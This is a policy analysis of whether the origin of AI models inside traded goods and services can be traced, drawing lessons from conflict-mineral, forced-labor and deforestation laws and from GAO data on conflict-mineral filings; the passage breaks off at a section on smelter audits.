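# Tracing the AI models inside traded goods and services: what conflict-mineral, forced-labor and deforestation rules show

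## What tracing the AI inside a product would involve

AI provenance is the record of who developed an AI model, in which country, and from which earlier models. It has become a trade question because companies now build AI into many goods and services, and a model from one country often reaches buyers in another inside a product sold under another company's name. Suppose a rule bars AI from certain countries, and a customs officer is inspecting a shipment of home security cameras. The officer can read the label, open the casing and look up the manufacturer, and still not learn who developed the model that recognizes faces. A regulator with the same question about a translation service that a foreign company sells over the internet has even less to work with, because there is no shipment to inspect.

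### How a model gets into a product

Present-day AI models consist mostly of weights, which are numbers, often billions of them, that a computer uses to turn an input such as a question or a picture into an output. The developer sets the weights by training, which means running the model on a lot of data and repeatedly adjusting them to improve the outputs. The finished weights are stored in a file. Seven billion weights at two bytes each take up 14 gigabytes, and engineers can shrink that to about 3.5 gigabytes, small enough for a phone, by storing each weight in half a byte.

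A manufacturer can store the model file in the device's memory. The device then works without a connection, and an investigator could in principle copy the file and study it, unless encryption prevents this. The manufacturer can instead keep the model in a data center. The product then holds only a small program that sends the user's words or picture over the internet and displays the response, so an officer who takes the product apart finds at most a web address. The seller can change the model at that address the day after the goods clear customs, and a software update can replace a model on the device just as easily. The tin in a phone, by contrast, is still the same tin five years after import.

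Up to three parties are involved with the model: the developer, which trained it; the host, whose computers run it; and the deployer, which puts it into something customers use. Sometimes one company does all three jobs, but at Airbnb they are split. Its customer service agent runs on Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, as Reuters reported in *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). Airbnb replied that the vast majority of its AI relies on American models, and that any Chinese ones are open versions it gets through approved US providers, according to a Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *防堵技術滲透 川普政府擬強制美企公開是否採用中國AI模型* (2026). By that account, the developer is Chinese while the host and deployer are American, and Airbnb's invoices for AI services would probably list only American companies.

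Airbnb can do this because Qwen comes in open-weight versions, which anyone may download, run and alter. The developer of a closed model keeps the file and sells access to it, so it has a list of customers, but the developer of an open-weight model has no such record of who holds the identical copies on servers around the world. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on open-weight policy, points out that the developer also cannot recall the model after release.

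Developers can also turn existing models into new ones, called derivatives. In fine-tuning, a company trains existing weights further on its own data, which alters the weights and the model's behavior, and it can give the result a new name. In distillation, a developer sends a large number of questions to an existing model and trains a second model on the answers, so no file changes hands. The second model has its own weights and may differ in size and design, but part of its behavior comes from the first. Developers can also merge models by averaging their weights.

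*AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) describes an app that transcribes and summarizes doctors' visits. One organization trains a general language model, the app's maker fine-tunes it, and two unrelated hospitals supply the data for the fine-tuning. That makes four contributors, not counting the suppliers of computing power. The paper draws such chains as graphs, with a point for each model or dataset and an arrow from each to whatever another firm builds from it. A firm at the end of the chain usually knows its direct suppliers and sometimes their suppliers, but generally not the whole graph.

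The components also blend. Hopkins and colleagues contrast Lego bricks, which keep their shape and color in any construction, with "a blended soup". They formally describe how two different histories, with different ancestors or adaptations, can produce models that behave identically. When that happens, questioning the final model cannot reveal which history is the true one. They define and illustrate this problem but do not measure how often real models lose all trace of their ancestry, so it is a possible limit on detection rather than proof that detection fails.

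Good records would get around the problem, but companies mostly do not keep them in a usable form. Conventional software usually comes with a list of the packages it depends on. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026), a study of how models with known security flaws spread, found that models pass through successive rounds of fine-tuning and into finished applications without any such list. The researchers could trace these paths only by combining several unconnected data sources. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) adds that existing documents, including the AI bill of materials (a machine-readable list of the models, data and software in an AI product), describe one item at a time and do not link it to the items it was derived from. The paper proposes a signed statement of each item's origins that a computer can check and that reveals no trade secrets. Companies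 all along the chain would have to agree on what they sign.

### A proposal to ban imports by the origin of their AI

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes that states create an International AI Organization to write minimum safety standards and certify the jurisdictions that adopt and enforce them. It would not certify firms or individual models. Participating states would ban imports of goods "whose supply chains embody AI" from uncertified jurisdictions, which would make tracing the AI inside products a customs matter. They could also stop exporting specialized chips to those jurisdictions. The closest precedent is civil aviation. A United Nations agency audits how well each state oversees its airlines, and the US aviation regulator can bar a country's airlines from operating in the United States if that oversight falls short.

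The proposal is mainly aimed at frontier AI, meaning general-purpose models capable enough to threaten public safety. Inside a certified country, regulators would license any training run above a certain amount of computation (for example, 10^24 arithmetic operations), the firms that do such training, and data centers with more than, say, 1,000 high-end chips. Training a model takes far more computing power than running it afterwards, which makes training a chokepoint, a stage with few firms where checks cover most of the flow. In a stronger version of the scheme, a state would have to write the import ban into its own law to get certified, so a government that let uncertified AI in would risk its own market access.

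Certifying countries would make tracing much easier, because an importer would have to show only that a developer had trained its model in a certified country, not how carefully the developer had tested it. But the paper words this duty in more than one way. In one passage the rule covers "relevant AI products" and their supply chains, and in another it covers "any AI involved in product development". Under the second wording, the rule would cover a wooden chair if its designer had used a foreign chatbot to work out the joints, even though the chair contains no model, connects to none, and looks the same as one designed without AI.

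Even under the narrower wording, the ban works only if some demanding conditions are met. Every relevant model must be assigned to a country. Importers must be able to find out which models their own and their suppliers' products depend on, and someone must be able to check what they declare. Models must also remain traceable to their original developer after fine-tuning and distillation, or a firm could hide a model's origin by training it a little more.

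Trager and colleagues say little about these conditions. They write that regulating some aspects of international civilian AI "appears feasible today", largely for political reasons, because governments, companies and civil society were already discussing domestic rules and an international layer seemed the natural next step. They are more guarded about tracing. In a footnote, they acknowledge that global supply chains can make AI products "nearly inscrutable" to regulators unless agencies can rely on each other's standards. They also say that software is harder to control than physical products, and they expect that export control frameworks will have to keep evolving to cope. Techniques do exist, they note, for marking who owns a digital file and for showing that nobody has tampered with it. But their example is a coalition that works mainly on labels for media such as photographs and video,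 which is quite different from tracing a fine-tuned model inside a camera.

Their evidence that such regimes succeed comes from aviation and finance. Civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019 while passenger numbers grew many thousandfold. The share of countries complying with the international recommendations on money laundering rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022, though they caution that money laundering is hard to measure. This is fair evidence that states will raise their standards to keep their access to markets. It has little bearing on tracing, because an airliner's country of registration is marked on its fuselage and doesn't need to be traced.

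Changes since 2023 have also made tracing harder. Chinese developers now give competitive models away, whereas the paper treats the spread of advanced models largely as a problem of theft and unauthorized copying. 商傳媒 names Alibaba's Qwen, DeepSeek and Moonshot's Kimi, and says American companies are adopting them because they perform well and cost much less than closed American models.

Tracing also bears on whether the ban would be lawful. The paper considers the ban compatible with international trade law on its face, but a country defending it at the World Trade Organization might have to pass a "necessity test", which partly depends on how much the measure contributes to its goal. The paper expects import controls to pass "as long as they are effective". A ban that customs officers could not apply to most of the products it covers would have some difficulty passing that test.

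### Why minerals, forced labor and deforestation are the comparison

Customs authorities already deal with attributes that can't be seen in a finished good. For example, the duty on a microwave oven can depend on where its steel was first melted, according to *The Visibility Gap*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. Three bodies of law go further and attach consequences to how and where a material was produced, often many steps up the supply chain from the final seller.

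Section 1502 of the 2010 US Dodd-Frank Act covers tin, tantalum, tungsten and gold from the Democratic Republic of the Congo and its neighbors, where armed groups have profited from mining. It relies on publicity by requiring companies to investigate where these metals come from and report what they find.

The Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act, a 2021 US law, targets forced labor in China's Xinjiang region, a large producer of cotton and of the silicon in solar panels. Under the law's rebuttable presumption, customs officers treat goods with any content from the region as made with forced labor unless the importer proves otherwise.

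The EU Deforestation Regulation of 2023 covers cattle, cocoa, coffee, palm oil, rubber, soy and wood, along with many products that contain them. It is meant to keep these goods off the EU market if they come from land deforested after 2020.

Tin from a militia's mine is the same metal as any other tin, and chocolate tastes the same whether or not forest was cleared to grow the cocoa. Conflict-mineral, forced-labor and deforestation rules therefore depend on a good's history, and which developer made the AI model inside a product is also part of that product's history. Applying these older rules also involves tracing goods through long chains of firms that know only their immediate suppliers, and through smelters, gins and mills that mix material from many sources. The mineral and forced-labor rules, at least, have been in force long enough to leave a record of filings, seizures and audits.

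Observers disagree about whether customs agencies can trace what goes into a product. S&P Global, in *Increased supply chain scrutiny at odds with customs enforcement capability* (2025), judged that most agencies cannot effectively examine the components and suppliers in a complex chain. CSIS, however, argues that AI and large-scale data analysis have made it realistic for the first time to trace components at scale. Both assessments concern physical goods. Forced-labor bans partly avoid the difficulty of tracing because, as openDemocracy notes, they let customs officers stop goods on suspicion.

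### Four ways to keep track of a mixed good

Firms that trade in such materials pass claims about them down the supply chain using one of a few bookkeeping methods, called chain-of-custody models ("model" here has nothing to do with AI). ISEAL's *Chain of custody models and definitions* (2016), a reference guide for sustainability standards, sets out four main types. For example, a trader might buy 30 tonnes of certified cocoa beans from farm A, 20 certified tonnes from farm B, and 50 tonnes with no certificate, for a total of 100 tonnes, and lose none along the way.

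| Method | What happens to the beans | What the buyer can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Identity preserved | The trader keeps A's 30 tonnes, B's 20 and the other 50 in three separate stores. | "These beans grew on farm A." |
| Segregated | The trader pools the beans from A and B, and keeps the other 50 tonnes apart. | "These beans are certified, but I can't tell which farm they came from." |
| Mass balance | The trader pours all 100 tonnes together and sells up to 50 of them as certified. | "The trader bought as much certified cocoa as it sold under that label. Mine may be uncertified." |
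| Book and claim | The trader sells all 100 tonnes as ordinary beans. The farms separately sell certificates for 50 tonnes. | "I hold certificates for 50 tonnes. My own beans could be from anywhere." |

ISO's *Chain of custody*, the international standard on the subject, also recognizes controlled blending, in which a firm mixes the two kinds of bean in a known proportion. ISEAL's *Chain of Custody Models and Definitions v2* (2025) has since added it. The looser methods exist for good reasons. Nobody can follow the current from one wind farm through a national grid, so electricity is the standard example of where book and claim makes sense. ISO's companion document on that method, also titled *Chain of custody* (2025), uses this example.

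Mass balance and book-and-claim can pay producers who behave well, but they cannot support a ban, because any sack from the trader's mixed store may contain banned beans. Circularise, which sells traceability software, therefore recommends identity preservation or segregation for materials that might come from conflict zones.

For AI, identity preservation would mean a record that follows one set of weights from the developer through each host to the product. A cloud company that offered only models from certified countries would be practicing segregation. Mass balance barely applies to AI because it depends on limited quantities. If 50 certified tonnes go in, at most 50 can come out as certified. A deployer can copy one certified model a million times, so there is no quantity to balance unless regulators count something else, such as the number of queries each model answers. Fine-tuning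 and merging also combine several parties' contributions in the same weights, unlike beans mixed in a silo, which remain separate and could in theory be sorted.

### Defining, detecting and enforcing

Tracing the AI in a traded product to a developer and a country depends on whether a law can define a model's origin, whether anyone can detect that origin from the product or from records, and whether a government can enforce a rule that depends on it.

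The model inside a product can be easy to identify but hard to classify, or the reverse. Reuters has reported which model Airbnb's customer service agent runs on, but it is still unclear whether a Chinese model on an American company's servers counts as Chinese AI, and whether it would still count after an American firm had fine-tuned it. Trager and colleagues go by where a model was trained, which does not settle the question when two companies have trained the same weights in two countries. For a camera with an unlabeled model in its memory, the legal definition may be perfectly clear, but there may be no way to find out whether the model meets it.

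If importers must declare the origin of their AI and false declarations carry heavy penalties, many firms will ask their suppliers and report honestly, even though no test could detect a false declaration. Detection matters most when a firm intends to lie or when an honest firm's supplier has lied to it.

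## What the mineral, forced-labor and deforestation laws make companies prove

Companies often don't know where their materials came from, and the conflict-mineral, forced-labor and deforestation laws treat that ignorance very differently. A US manufacturer that doesn't know where its tin was mined can usually report on its inquiries and keep selling. An importer that can't trace the cotton in a shipment of shirts will probably lose the shipment if customs officers suspect the cotton came from Xinjiang. The EU's deforestation rules will bar a company from putting cocoa on the market if it can't locate the farms that grew it, even if nobody suspects a problem.

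### Dodd-Frank: inquire and report

Section 1502 of the Dodd-Frank Act works through securities law, so it applies only to companies whose shares trade publicly in the United States. A 2008 Senate bill would have banned imports of certain products containing tin or tantalum ore from mines run by abusive armed groups in the Congo. Congress eventually chose disclosure instead, hoping that publicity would make buyers more careful and so reduce the armed groups' income. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) put Section 1502 into effect through a rule, *Conflict Minerals* (2012), which has three steps.

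A company first works out whether the rule covers its products, meaning those that contain tin, tantalum, tungsten or gold and need the metal to function or to be made. There is no minimum quantity, so a dab of solder can be enough. A catalyst doesn't count if none of it stays in the product, and neither does metal in the factory's machines and computers. An AI rule with the same exclusions would cover the model inside a camera but not a chatbot that helped someone design a wooden chair. It is unclear whether the import ban of Trager and colleagues would cover the chair.

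The rule also exempts a company that only puts its own brand on another firm's generic product. A company counts as having "contracted to manufacture" a product only if it had some influence over the product's materials or components. Under an AI rule with this exemption, a retailer could sell a generic camera under its own logo without asking which AI model was in it.

The second step is a "reasonable country of origin inquiry", in which the company tries to find out whether any of its metal came from the Democratic Republic of the Congo or the nine countries around it, or from scrap. The SEC does not prescribe a method, but the company must design the inquiry reasonably and carry it out in good faith. Most companies send their suppliers a standard industry questionnaire, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray's guide for filers, *US Conflict Minerals Compliance in 2026* (2026). A company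 can do without some of the answers as long as it doesn't ignore warning signs, according to *Do I need information from all my suppliers*, an advice page from the Responsible Minerals Initiative, an industry body.

The SEC originally proposed that any company unable to rule out a Congolese origin would have to move on to the third step. Under the final rule, a company moves on only if it knows that its metal came from the region or has reason to believe that it may have. Otherwise it briefly describes its inquiry on Form SD and is finished for the year. The SEC also dropped a proposed requirement to keep records supporting the conclusion. A company therefore has less work to do if it finds out less, as long as it inquires in good faith.

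In the third step, the company investigates the source and chain of custody of its metal, using a recognized framework. The only one available for newly mined metal is guidance from the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries. The company then attaches a Conflict Minerals Report to its form. The report names the smelters and refiners the company has identified and the countries of origin, and describes what the company did to find the mine. The 2012 rule also required an independent auditor to judge whether the company had designed its investigation in line with the framework and had taken the steps it described, but not whether the metal was conflict-free.

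Much of this third step is no longer binding. The rule originally required companies to describe any product they could not clear as having "not been found to be 'DRC conflict free'". For the first two years, or four for smaller companies, they could write "DRC conflict undeterminable" instead, because the SEC accepted that tracing methods still had to develop. In April 2014 a federal appeals court held that the compulsory description violated the First Amendment. The SEC then suspended the audit requirement, except for companies that choose to call a product "DRC conflict free". In April 2017 SEC staff said they would not recommend enforcement against companies that stopped after the second step, even if the rule required them to go on (statement reproduced in Morrison 2017, *Corp Fin Posts Update on Conflict Minerals Disclosure Compliance/Enforcement*).

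Skadden's *Conflict Minerals Disclosures Due June 1, 2026* (2026) reports no notable change since then. Companies must still make the origin inquiry and file Form SD each year. Most also attach a Conflict Minerals Report, which Ropes & Gray attributed partly to habit and partly to confusion about how to apply the 2017 statement. In June 2026 the chairman and vice chairman of the House Financial Services Committee urged President Trump to waive or overhaul the rule on national security grounds, as the law permits. They argued that it had helped China expand its influence over Central African minerals, according to Ripon Advance's *Hill, Huizenga call on Trump to help reinforce U.S. access* (2026).

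An investor who loses money by relying on a misleading statement in a Form SD may be able to sue the company. But Section 1502 doesn't ban any goods. A company could truthfully report that its tin came from a mine that pays a militia and keep buying there without violating the section.

### The Uyghur Act: tainted until the importer proves otherwise

The Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act (UFLPA) has applied at the US border since June 21, 2022. It covers goods "mined, produced, or manufactured wholly or in part" in Xinjiang and goods from certain named firms. According to King & Spalding's *CBP Issues Operational Guidance for Importers*, customs must presume that these goods were made with forced labor and keep them out unless the importer shows otherwise by "clear and convincing evidence". That is a higher standard than in most American civil cases, where a claim only has to be more likely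 true than not. The presumption also covers goods made in other countries with Xinjiang components, according to JD Supra's *CBP Issues Operational Guidance*. A shirt sewn in Vietnam is therefore covered if some of its cotton grew in Xinjiang.

The government publishes the names of the firms on the UFLPA Entity List. Some are outside Xinjiang, because the list can include factories elsewhere in China that take in workers under state labor transfers. The presumption covers everything a listed firm makes. This makes the officer's job much simpler, because an invoice usually names the supplier but not the place where the cotton was grown.

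In June 2026 US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) released new guidance for importers on this act and the other forced-labor laws it enforces. McAllister, Akers and colleagues (2026) explain in *New Compliance Tools* that the guidance separates cases where CBP suspects a link to Xinjiang or a listed firm from cases where it has determined that there is one. If CBP only suspects a link, it may detain or exclude the goods, and a detention notice gives the importer 30 days to respond. If it has determined that there is a link, it excludes the goods, and the importer can then export them, destroy them, or file a protest with evidence within 180 days.

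An importer has two ways to get detained goods released. Suppose CBP detains a shipment of solar panels because it suspects that the silicon came from Xinjiang. In an "applicability review", the importer tries to show that the law doesn't cover the panels, for example because the silicon came from Germany and no listed firm handled any of the materials. In an "exception review", the importer accepts that the law applies and tries to rebut the presumption by proving that nobody was forced to work on the silicon. The second is much harder, because it means proving a negative about workplaces that outsiders can rarely inspect freely.

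A ban on AI from particular countries would need only the equivalent of an applicability review. The UFLPA treats Xinjiang origin as a sign of forced labor, so an importer can at least try to argue that its goods were made without it. If a law bans the origin itself, the only dispute would be over whether the model came from a banned country, and the quality of the records would matter even more.

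CBP has demanding standards for records, and importers should be able to trace a product back to its raw materials. *Human Rights Due Diligence vs Documentary Compliance*, the law firm Steptoe's comparison of American and European guidance, lists supply-chain maps, purchase orders, proof of payment, bills of lading and production records. McAllister and colleagues warn that CBP is unlikely to accept affidavits, redacted or untranslated documents, or incomplete information about suppliers further up the chain. Missing information about a single supplier can undermine an entire exception request. A supplier's signed promise might satisfy a company filling in Form SD, but it is little help to an importer whose panels are being held in a warehouse. CBP may also use chemical tests to check claims about where a material came from.

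Under the UFLPA, CBP doesn't have to build a new case against every product from Xinjiang. Under the older general ban on forced-labor goods, in Section 307 of the Tariff Act of 1930, CBP needs a reasonable suspicion about particular goods before ordering its officers to hold them. The importer then has three months to export the goods, destroy them, or show that they are admissible. To seize goods, CBP generally needs a formal finding, which requires the stronger standard of probable cause. CBP issued only five hold orders in 2025 and four in the first half of 2026.

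A 2017 sanctions law also presumes forced labor in anything that North Korean citizens produce, anywhere in the world. American customs law can presume forced labor based on where goods were made, whether a named company made them, or the workers' nationality. Lawmakers writing a rule on AI would face a similar choice when a Chinese company trains a model in Singapore.

### The deforestation regulation: no statement, no sale

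The 2023 EU Deforestation Regulation (EUDR) requires companies to submit a due diligence statement through an online system before they place coffee, beef or another covered product on the EU market or export it from the EU. A company must collect the coordinates of every plot of land where the commodity was produced. It must also assess the risk that the land was deforested after 2020 or that the producers broke local law, and it may go ahead only if that risk is negligible.

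If a shipment of cocoa mixes beans from 300 farms, the company needs the coordinates for all 300. This rules out mass balance, which lets in beans of unknown origin. A trader can still mix beans from different farms, but only if every tonne comes from a known plot that meets the rules. The regulation doesn't require the trader to work out which farm grew a particular bean, which would be impossible once the beans are in the silo.

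The regulation was going to require many companies further along the chain to submit their own statements. The European Commission's *Delay until December 2026 and other developments* explains that an amendment in December 2025 left this duty solely with the company that first places the product on the market. That company passes on its statement's reference number, which companies downstream collect and keep. A chocolate maker that buys imported cocoa butter therefore needs the importer's number but doesn't need a map of the West African farms. The larger downstream companies must also register in the online system, and everyone must keep the details of their suppliers and business customers for five years. Very small producers in countries that the EU rates as low-risk file a single simplified declaration.

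The change removes a lot of duplicate work, but it also makes later companies rely more on the first statement. If an importer submits false coordinates, the number attached to them can pass through several factories without anyone looking at the coordinates again. A regulator that found the problem could use that number to trace the affected goods forward if everyone had kept it.

The EU has twice postponed the regulation, which was due to apply to larger companies from December 30, 2024. A first amendment moved this date to the end of 2025, and the December 2025 amendment moved it to December 30, 2026. Most micro and small companies have until June 30, 2027.

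The new date appears to be holding. EUbusiness' *Brussels adopts implementation measures for EU's Deforestation Regulation* (2026) reports that the Commission adopted measures in July 2026 on which products the regulation covers. In *New January 1 EU deforestation regulations launch looks set in stone*, Condon (2026) reported that a September webinar for Australian exporters seemed to remove any remaining doubt about the start date. At the end of October, Euronews' *EU deforestation law faces enforcement test before kicking-in* (2026) still described the law as about to take effect. Because of the two delays, there is no enforcement record yet, so any judgment of how well the design works has to rest on the law's text and companies' preparations.

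Companies that break the rules can lose the goods and the revenue from them. Member states must also provide for fines, and the maximum fine must be at least 4% of a company's annual turnover in the EU.

### Europe's ban on forced-labor goods

The EU has also adopted a ban on products made with forced labor, which should be fully in effect in December 2027 (Murphy 2026, *An International Blueprint for Forced Labor Import Bans*). Unlike the UFLPA, the ban contains no presumption that goods from a particular region are made with forced labor. Authorities investigate suspect products in two stages and can take them off the market.

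The European Commission's guidance for companies focuses on management systems: policies, risk assessments, and procedures for correcting problems. Steptoe points out that the authorities can still ban a product, however good the company's system, if the company finds forced labor among its suppliers and fails to end it. Companies will therefore need much the same tracing records as in the United States.

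Steptoe expects other countries to follow the American emphasis on documents, because customs officers have little time. They can check an invoice against a shipping record by a standard procedure, but they can't easily judge whether a company's efforts were "meaningful". This reasoning seems right for goods that leave a trail of invoices, though relying on documents favors the companies with the best paperwork.

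The EU and Switzerland have their own disclosure rules for minerals, and the law firm Ropes & Gray advises American filers to check that their reports under those rules match their Form SD.

| Law | Who bears the burden | What proof is accepted | How far up the chain | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dodd-Frank Section 1502 | The company must inquire, but need not reach an answer | A good-faith inquiry, usually based on supplier questionnaires | To the country of origin; the duty to look for the mine is not enforced | Investor lawsuits over misleading filings; the goods stay on sale |
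| UFLPA | The importer, once CBP suspects or finds a link | Transaction, shipping and production records | To the raw material, however small the amount | CBP keeps the shipment out |
| EUDR (larger companies from December 30, 2026) | The company that first places the goods on the market | A statement backed by plot coordinates and a risk assessment | To the plot of land | Fines and confiscation |
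| EU forced labor regulation (December 2027) | The authorities must investigate and make the case | Tracing records and evidence that due diligence works in practice | To any stage of production | A ban on selling or exporting the product |

### Murphy's blueprint and the argument over presumptions

Laura Murphy, a fellow at Harvard's Carr-Ryan Center for Human Rights, wrote the blueprint after consulting specialists from eleven countries. It is meant for governments that want their own import ban, and it draws heavily on the UFLPA. The government would publish a list of companies, products, sectors and regions where it has "reasonable cause" to believe forced labor occurs. Anyone could nominate an addition, and there would be clear criteria for removal. As with the UFLPA, the ban would apply however little of a product was made with forced labor.

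The presumption would cover every company on the list, and any region or sector where the state imposes forced labor and outside pressure can't remedy it. Murphy would also legally require companies to trace their supply chains back to the raw materials, perhaps phasing this in over three years. Governments would publish their decisions and the supporting evidence. They would either adopt one another's enforcement actions immediately or decide within six months whether to do so.

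The standard of proof is the weakest part of the plan. Murphy writes that a presumption is only relevant where the authority has established forced labor, but a company can get onto the list on reasonable cause, a much lower standard. The importer would then have to disprove forced labor that the government had never fully proved. Murphy's reason for the low threshold is that agencies have tended to demand more evidence than the law requires, which has hurt enforcement.

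The main argument for presumptions is that importers are better placed than governments to get the evidence. An importer can require suppliers by contract to open their records and drop any that refuse, while a US customs officer has no power over a spinning mill in Xinjiang. A presumption also penalizes importers for not knowing where their materials come from, whereas the SEC's rule makes not knowing fairly convenient. According to Murphy, companies trace their supply chains much better than they used to, even where no law requires it, because they fear losing access to the American market. She also cites emerging evidence that companies are more likely to remove forced-labor materials when the law requires them to.

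But a presumption also stops honest importers with bad records. Small companies are particularly exposed, because they can't easily pay for supply-chain mapping or press a large supplier for its documents. Buyers may also abandon a suspect supplier or region rather than investigate it, which can leave the workers worse off. Murphy wants buyers to try to fix the problem before leaving, except where the state imposes the forced labor. Several mining companies and African officials raised the same worry about the much milder SEC rule, telling the SEC that it could amount to an embargo on Congolese minerals. The Enough Project, a campaign group, replied that the country's reserves were too large for the world to ignore.

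For AI, even an honest importer might not be able to get the proof. Cotton is sold at each stage, so there should be an invoice somewhere, even if it takes months to find. But a programmer at a camera factory can download an open-weight model for free and leave no invoice or bill of lading. If the law presumed that models of unknown origin came from a banned country, the factory might be unable to clear itself even if it had used a permitted model. A presumption would work better with a duty to record the model when someone builds it into a product, much as the EUDR requires coordinates before the first sale.

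Murphy warns that governments may also be tempted to use presumptions against trade rivals while sparing their own producers, and proposes published criteria that apply equally to every country. The risk grows as governments adopt one another's lists. In a January 2026 trade agreement, Guatemala promised to presumptively ban goods from companies that the United States has acted against under Section 307. Malaysia and Cambodia promised less: they "may acknowledge" such decisions and are to take "appropriate action" to keep out those companies' goods. A company that the United States listed by mistake could lose the Guatemalan market as well, and would have to clear its name in a country where it may never have sold anything.

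## What company filings and third-party audits found

Companies have filed public reports under the conflict-mineral rule every year since 2014. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, has analyzed samples of these filings. Most companies sent questionnaires to their suppliers, and many consulted audits of smelters. Still, about two-thirds of the companies that investigated in 2015 couldn't say where their metals came from, and about three-fifths couldn't in 2023.

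### The filings from 2015 to 2023

For each year, GAO drew a random sample of 100 filings from the SEC's public database. An analyst read each one and recorded what the company had concluded: that its metals may have come from the covered countries (the Congo and its nine neighbors), that they came from elsewhere, that they were scrap, or that it couldn't tell. Companies that gave no clear answer, or more than one, went into a separate category. A second analyst checked the results. Estimates from a sample this size can be off by up to 10 percentage points.

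The analysts did not check whether the companies' filings were accurate, and GAO notes that the exercise "was not a compliance review". The figures therefore show how much companies said they knew. Each filing covers the metals a company used in the previous calendar year.

The series covers only companies that carried out due diligence after the origin inquiry. It starts with the 2015 filings, which GAO analyzed in *SEC Conflict Minerals Rule* (2016). Most companies that filed in 2014 also couldn't determine the source of their minerals, according to a summary on Jim Hamilton's blog (2015), but that figure describes the inquiry stage and isn't comparable. The 2021 figure comes from a trade-press article that quotes GAO, Supply Chain Connect's *Getting Conflict Minerals Out of the Supply Chain*.

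| Year filed | Unable to tell after due diligence | What these companies could not establish | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 67% | The source of the minerals | GAO, August 2016 |
| 2016 | 55% | The source, "definitively" | GAO, June 2018 |
| 2017 | 47% | The source, "definitively" | GAO, June 2018 |
| 2018 | 61% | The source | GAO, September 2019 |
| 2019 | 68% | The source and chain of custody | GAO, September 2020 |
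| 2020 | 44% | Whether the minerals came from the covered countries | GAO, July 2021 |
| 2021 | 47% | Whether they came from the covered countries | Supply Chain Connect |
| 2022 | 53% | Whether they came from the covered countries | GAO, July 2023 |
| 2023 | 62% | Whether they came from the covered countries | GAO, October 2024 |

Until 2019, GAO described companies that couldn't confirm the source of their minerals, but from 2020 it described companies that couldn't tell whether the minerals came from the covered countries. The later question should be easier to answer, since a company could rule out Central Africa without finding the mine. The summary of the October 2024 report returns to the word "source", but the body uses the same wording for the 2023 result as for the 2022 one.

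Some of the movement from year to year is probably noise. Two samples of this size can differ by about 14 points by chance, so the rise from 53% to 62% may be chance. The fall from 68% to 44% is less likely to be, and the change in wording may account for part of it. The series shows no steady improvement. Of all the companies that filed, not just those that did due diligence, about 53% couldn't tell in 2015 and about 58% couldn't in 2023. GAO's October 2024 report was the last that the Dodd-Frank Act required.

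Companies did make progress at the earlier stage, the origin inquiry. The share that reached a preliminary conclusion rose from 30% in 2014 to 49% in 2015, because suppliers put more information into their questionnaires, and had reached 63% by 2023. The growth since 2015 came from an increase, from 29% to 47%, in the share of companies concluding that their metals may have come from the covered countries. The share that could rule this out did not grow.

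In 2023, 33% of companies couldn't tell where their metals came from after the inquiry, while 62% of those that went on to investigate couldn't tell at the end. The second figure is probably higher because, in the inquiry, a company only has to decide whether it has reason to believe that its metals may come from the region, and a smelter that buys some ore in Rwanda is reason enough. It is much harder to determine where the metal in a particular product came from.

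For its 2025 filing, Apple required every supplier that uses the four metals to complete the standard questionnaire and every smelter it identified to undergo an independent audit each year, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple says latest conflict minerals review found no basis to link suppliers*. Apple says its metals may have come from the Congo or its neighbors, and that it found no reasonable basis for concluding that any of the smelters had financed armed groups there. But it doesn't buy ore directly, and it "cannot always determine the countries of origin" of the metals in its products. A campaign group sued Apple in November 2025, claiming that its supply chain still included minerals linked to armed groups and forced labor, which Apple denies. Few companies have as much power over their suppliers as Apple, so a smaller company is unlikely to do better with the same tools.

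Companies were even less able to say whether their metals had financed armed groups, which is what Congress cared about. In 2015, about 97% of those that did due diligence couldn't determine this. Only 3% could in 2022 and 15% in 2023, and all of those companies reported that their metals had not benefited armed groups. These answers are weak evidence, because a company that suspected a link might well prefer to write that it couldn't tell. People in the industry told GAO that some companies are cautious about disclosing supply-chain risks because they fear a consumer backlash.

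### Why the questionnaires leave a gap

The standard questionnaire is the Responsible Minerals Initiative's Conflict Minerals Reporting Template. A laptop company, for example, sends it to its direct suppliers. The circuit-board supplier reports which of the four metals its boards contain and which smelters processed them. It usually has to ask its own suppliers, who ask theirs, until someone can name the smelters. The laptop company then combines the answers into one list.

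About 95% of the companies that filed in 2023 surveyed their suppliers, and 42% of those reported that some suppliers hadn't responded. Some distributors refused, saying they weren't manufacturers. About 43% of all filers complained of incomplete or inaccurate answers. People in the industry told GAO that one company may have around 1,000 suppliers across many tiers, and that an electronics component can go back and forth between two or three factories several times before it moves on.

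Even complete and honest answers can leave a company unsure what is in its products, because some suppliers report on everything they make, including items they did not sell to that company. The laptop company may therefore get a list of 200 smelters without learning which of them processed the tin in its circuit boards. A questionnaire about AI would have the same weakness. If a software supplier used five models across its products and listed all five for every customer, a camera maker would learn that its cameras might contain a Chinese model, but not whether they did.

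Gold is the hardest of the four metals to trace because a small amount is valuable and easy to carry, and about 68% of the companies that filed in 2023 used it. One person GAO interviewed said firms near the mines can hardly determine where gold came from without massive investments in tracing.

Companies also have little reason to do more. They face no sanction for buying minerals that supported the conflict, as Kavanagh noted in *Some US companies not filing conflict-mineral reports, GAO says*. SEC staff also don't recommend enforcing the due diligence step. People GAO interviewed said that some companies believe the SEC doesn't review the filings at all, and that some treat them as a bureaucratic exercise. The number of filings fell from 1,321 in 2014 to 1,005 in 2022, then rose to 1,017 in 2023. SEC officials attributed the decline to factors such as mergers, while some in the industry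 suspected that companies had stopped filing because they didn't expect to be punished. Others told GAO that companies keep reporting because their customers demand it.

It is hard to tell how much of the gap comes from weak incentives and how much from the difficulty of the task. Apple applies a lot of pressure and still can't always trace its metals, which suggests that the difficulty is real. But stronger penalties would probably get more distributors to return their questionnaires.

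### Smelter and refiner audits

A limited number of smelters and refiners process ore from thousands of mines into metal for thousands of manufacturers. If auditors could check them all, a manufacturer would only need to know which ones had processed its metal.

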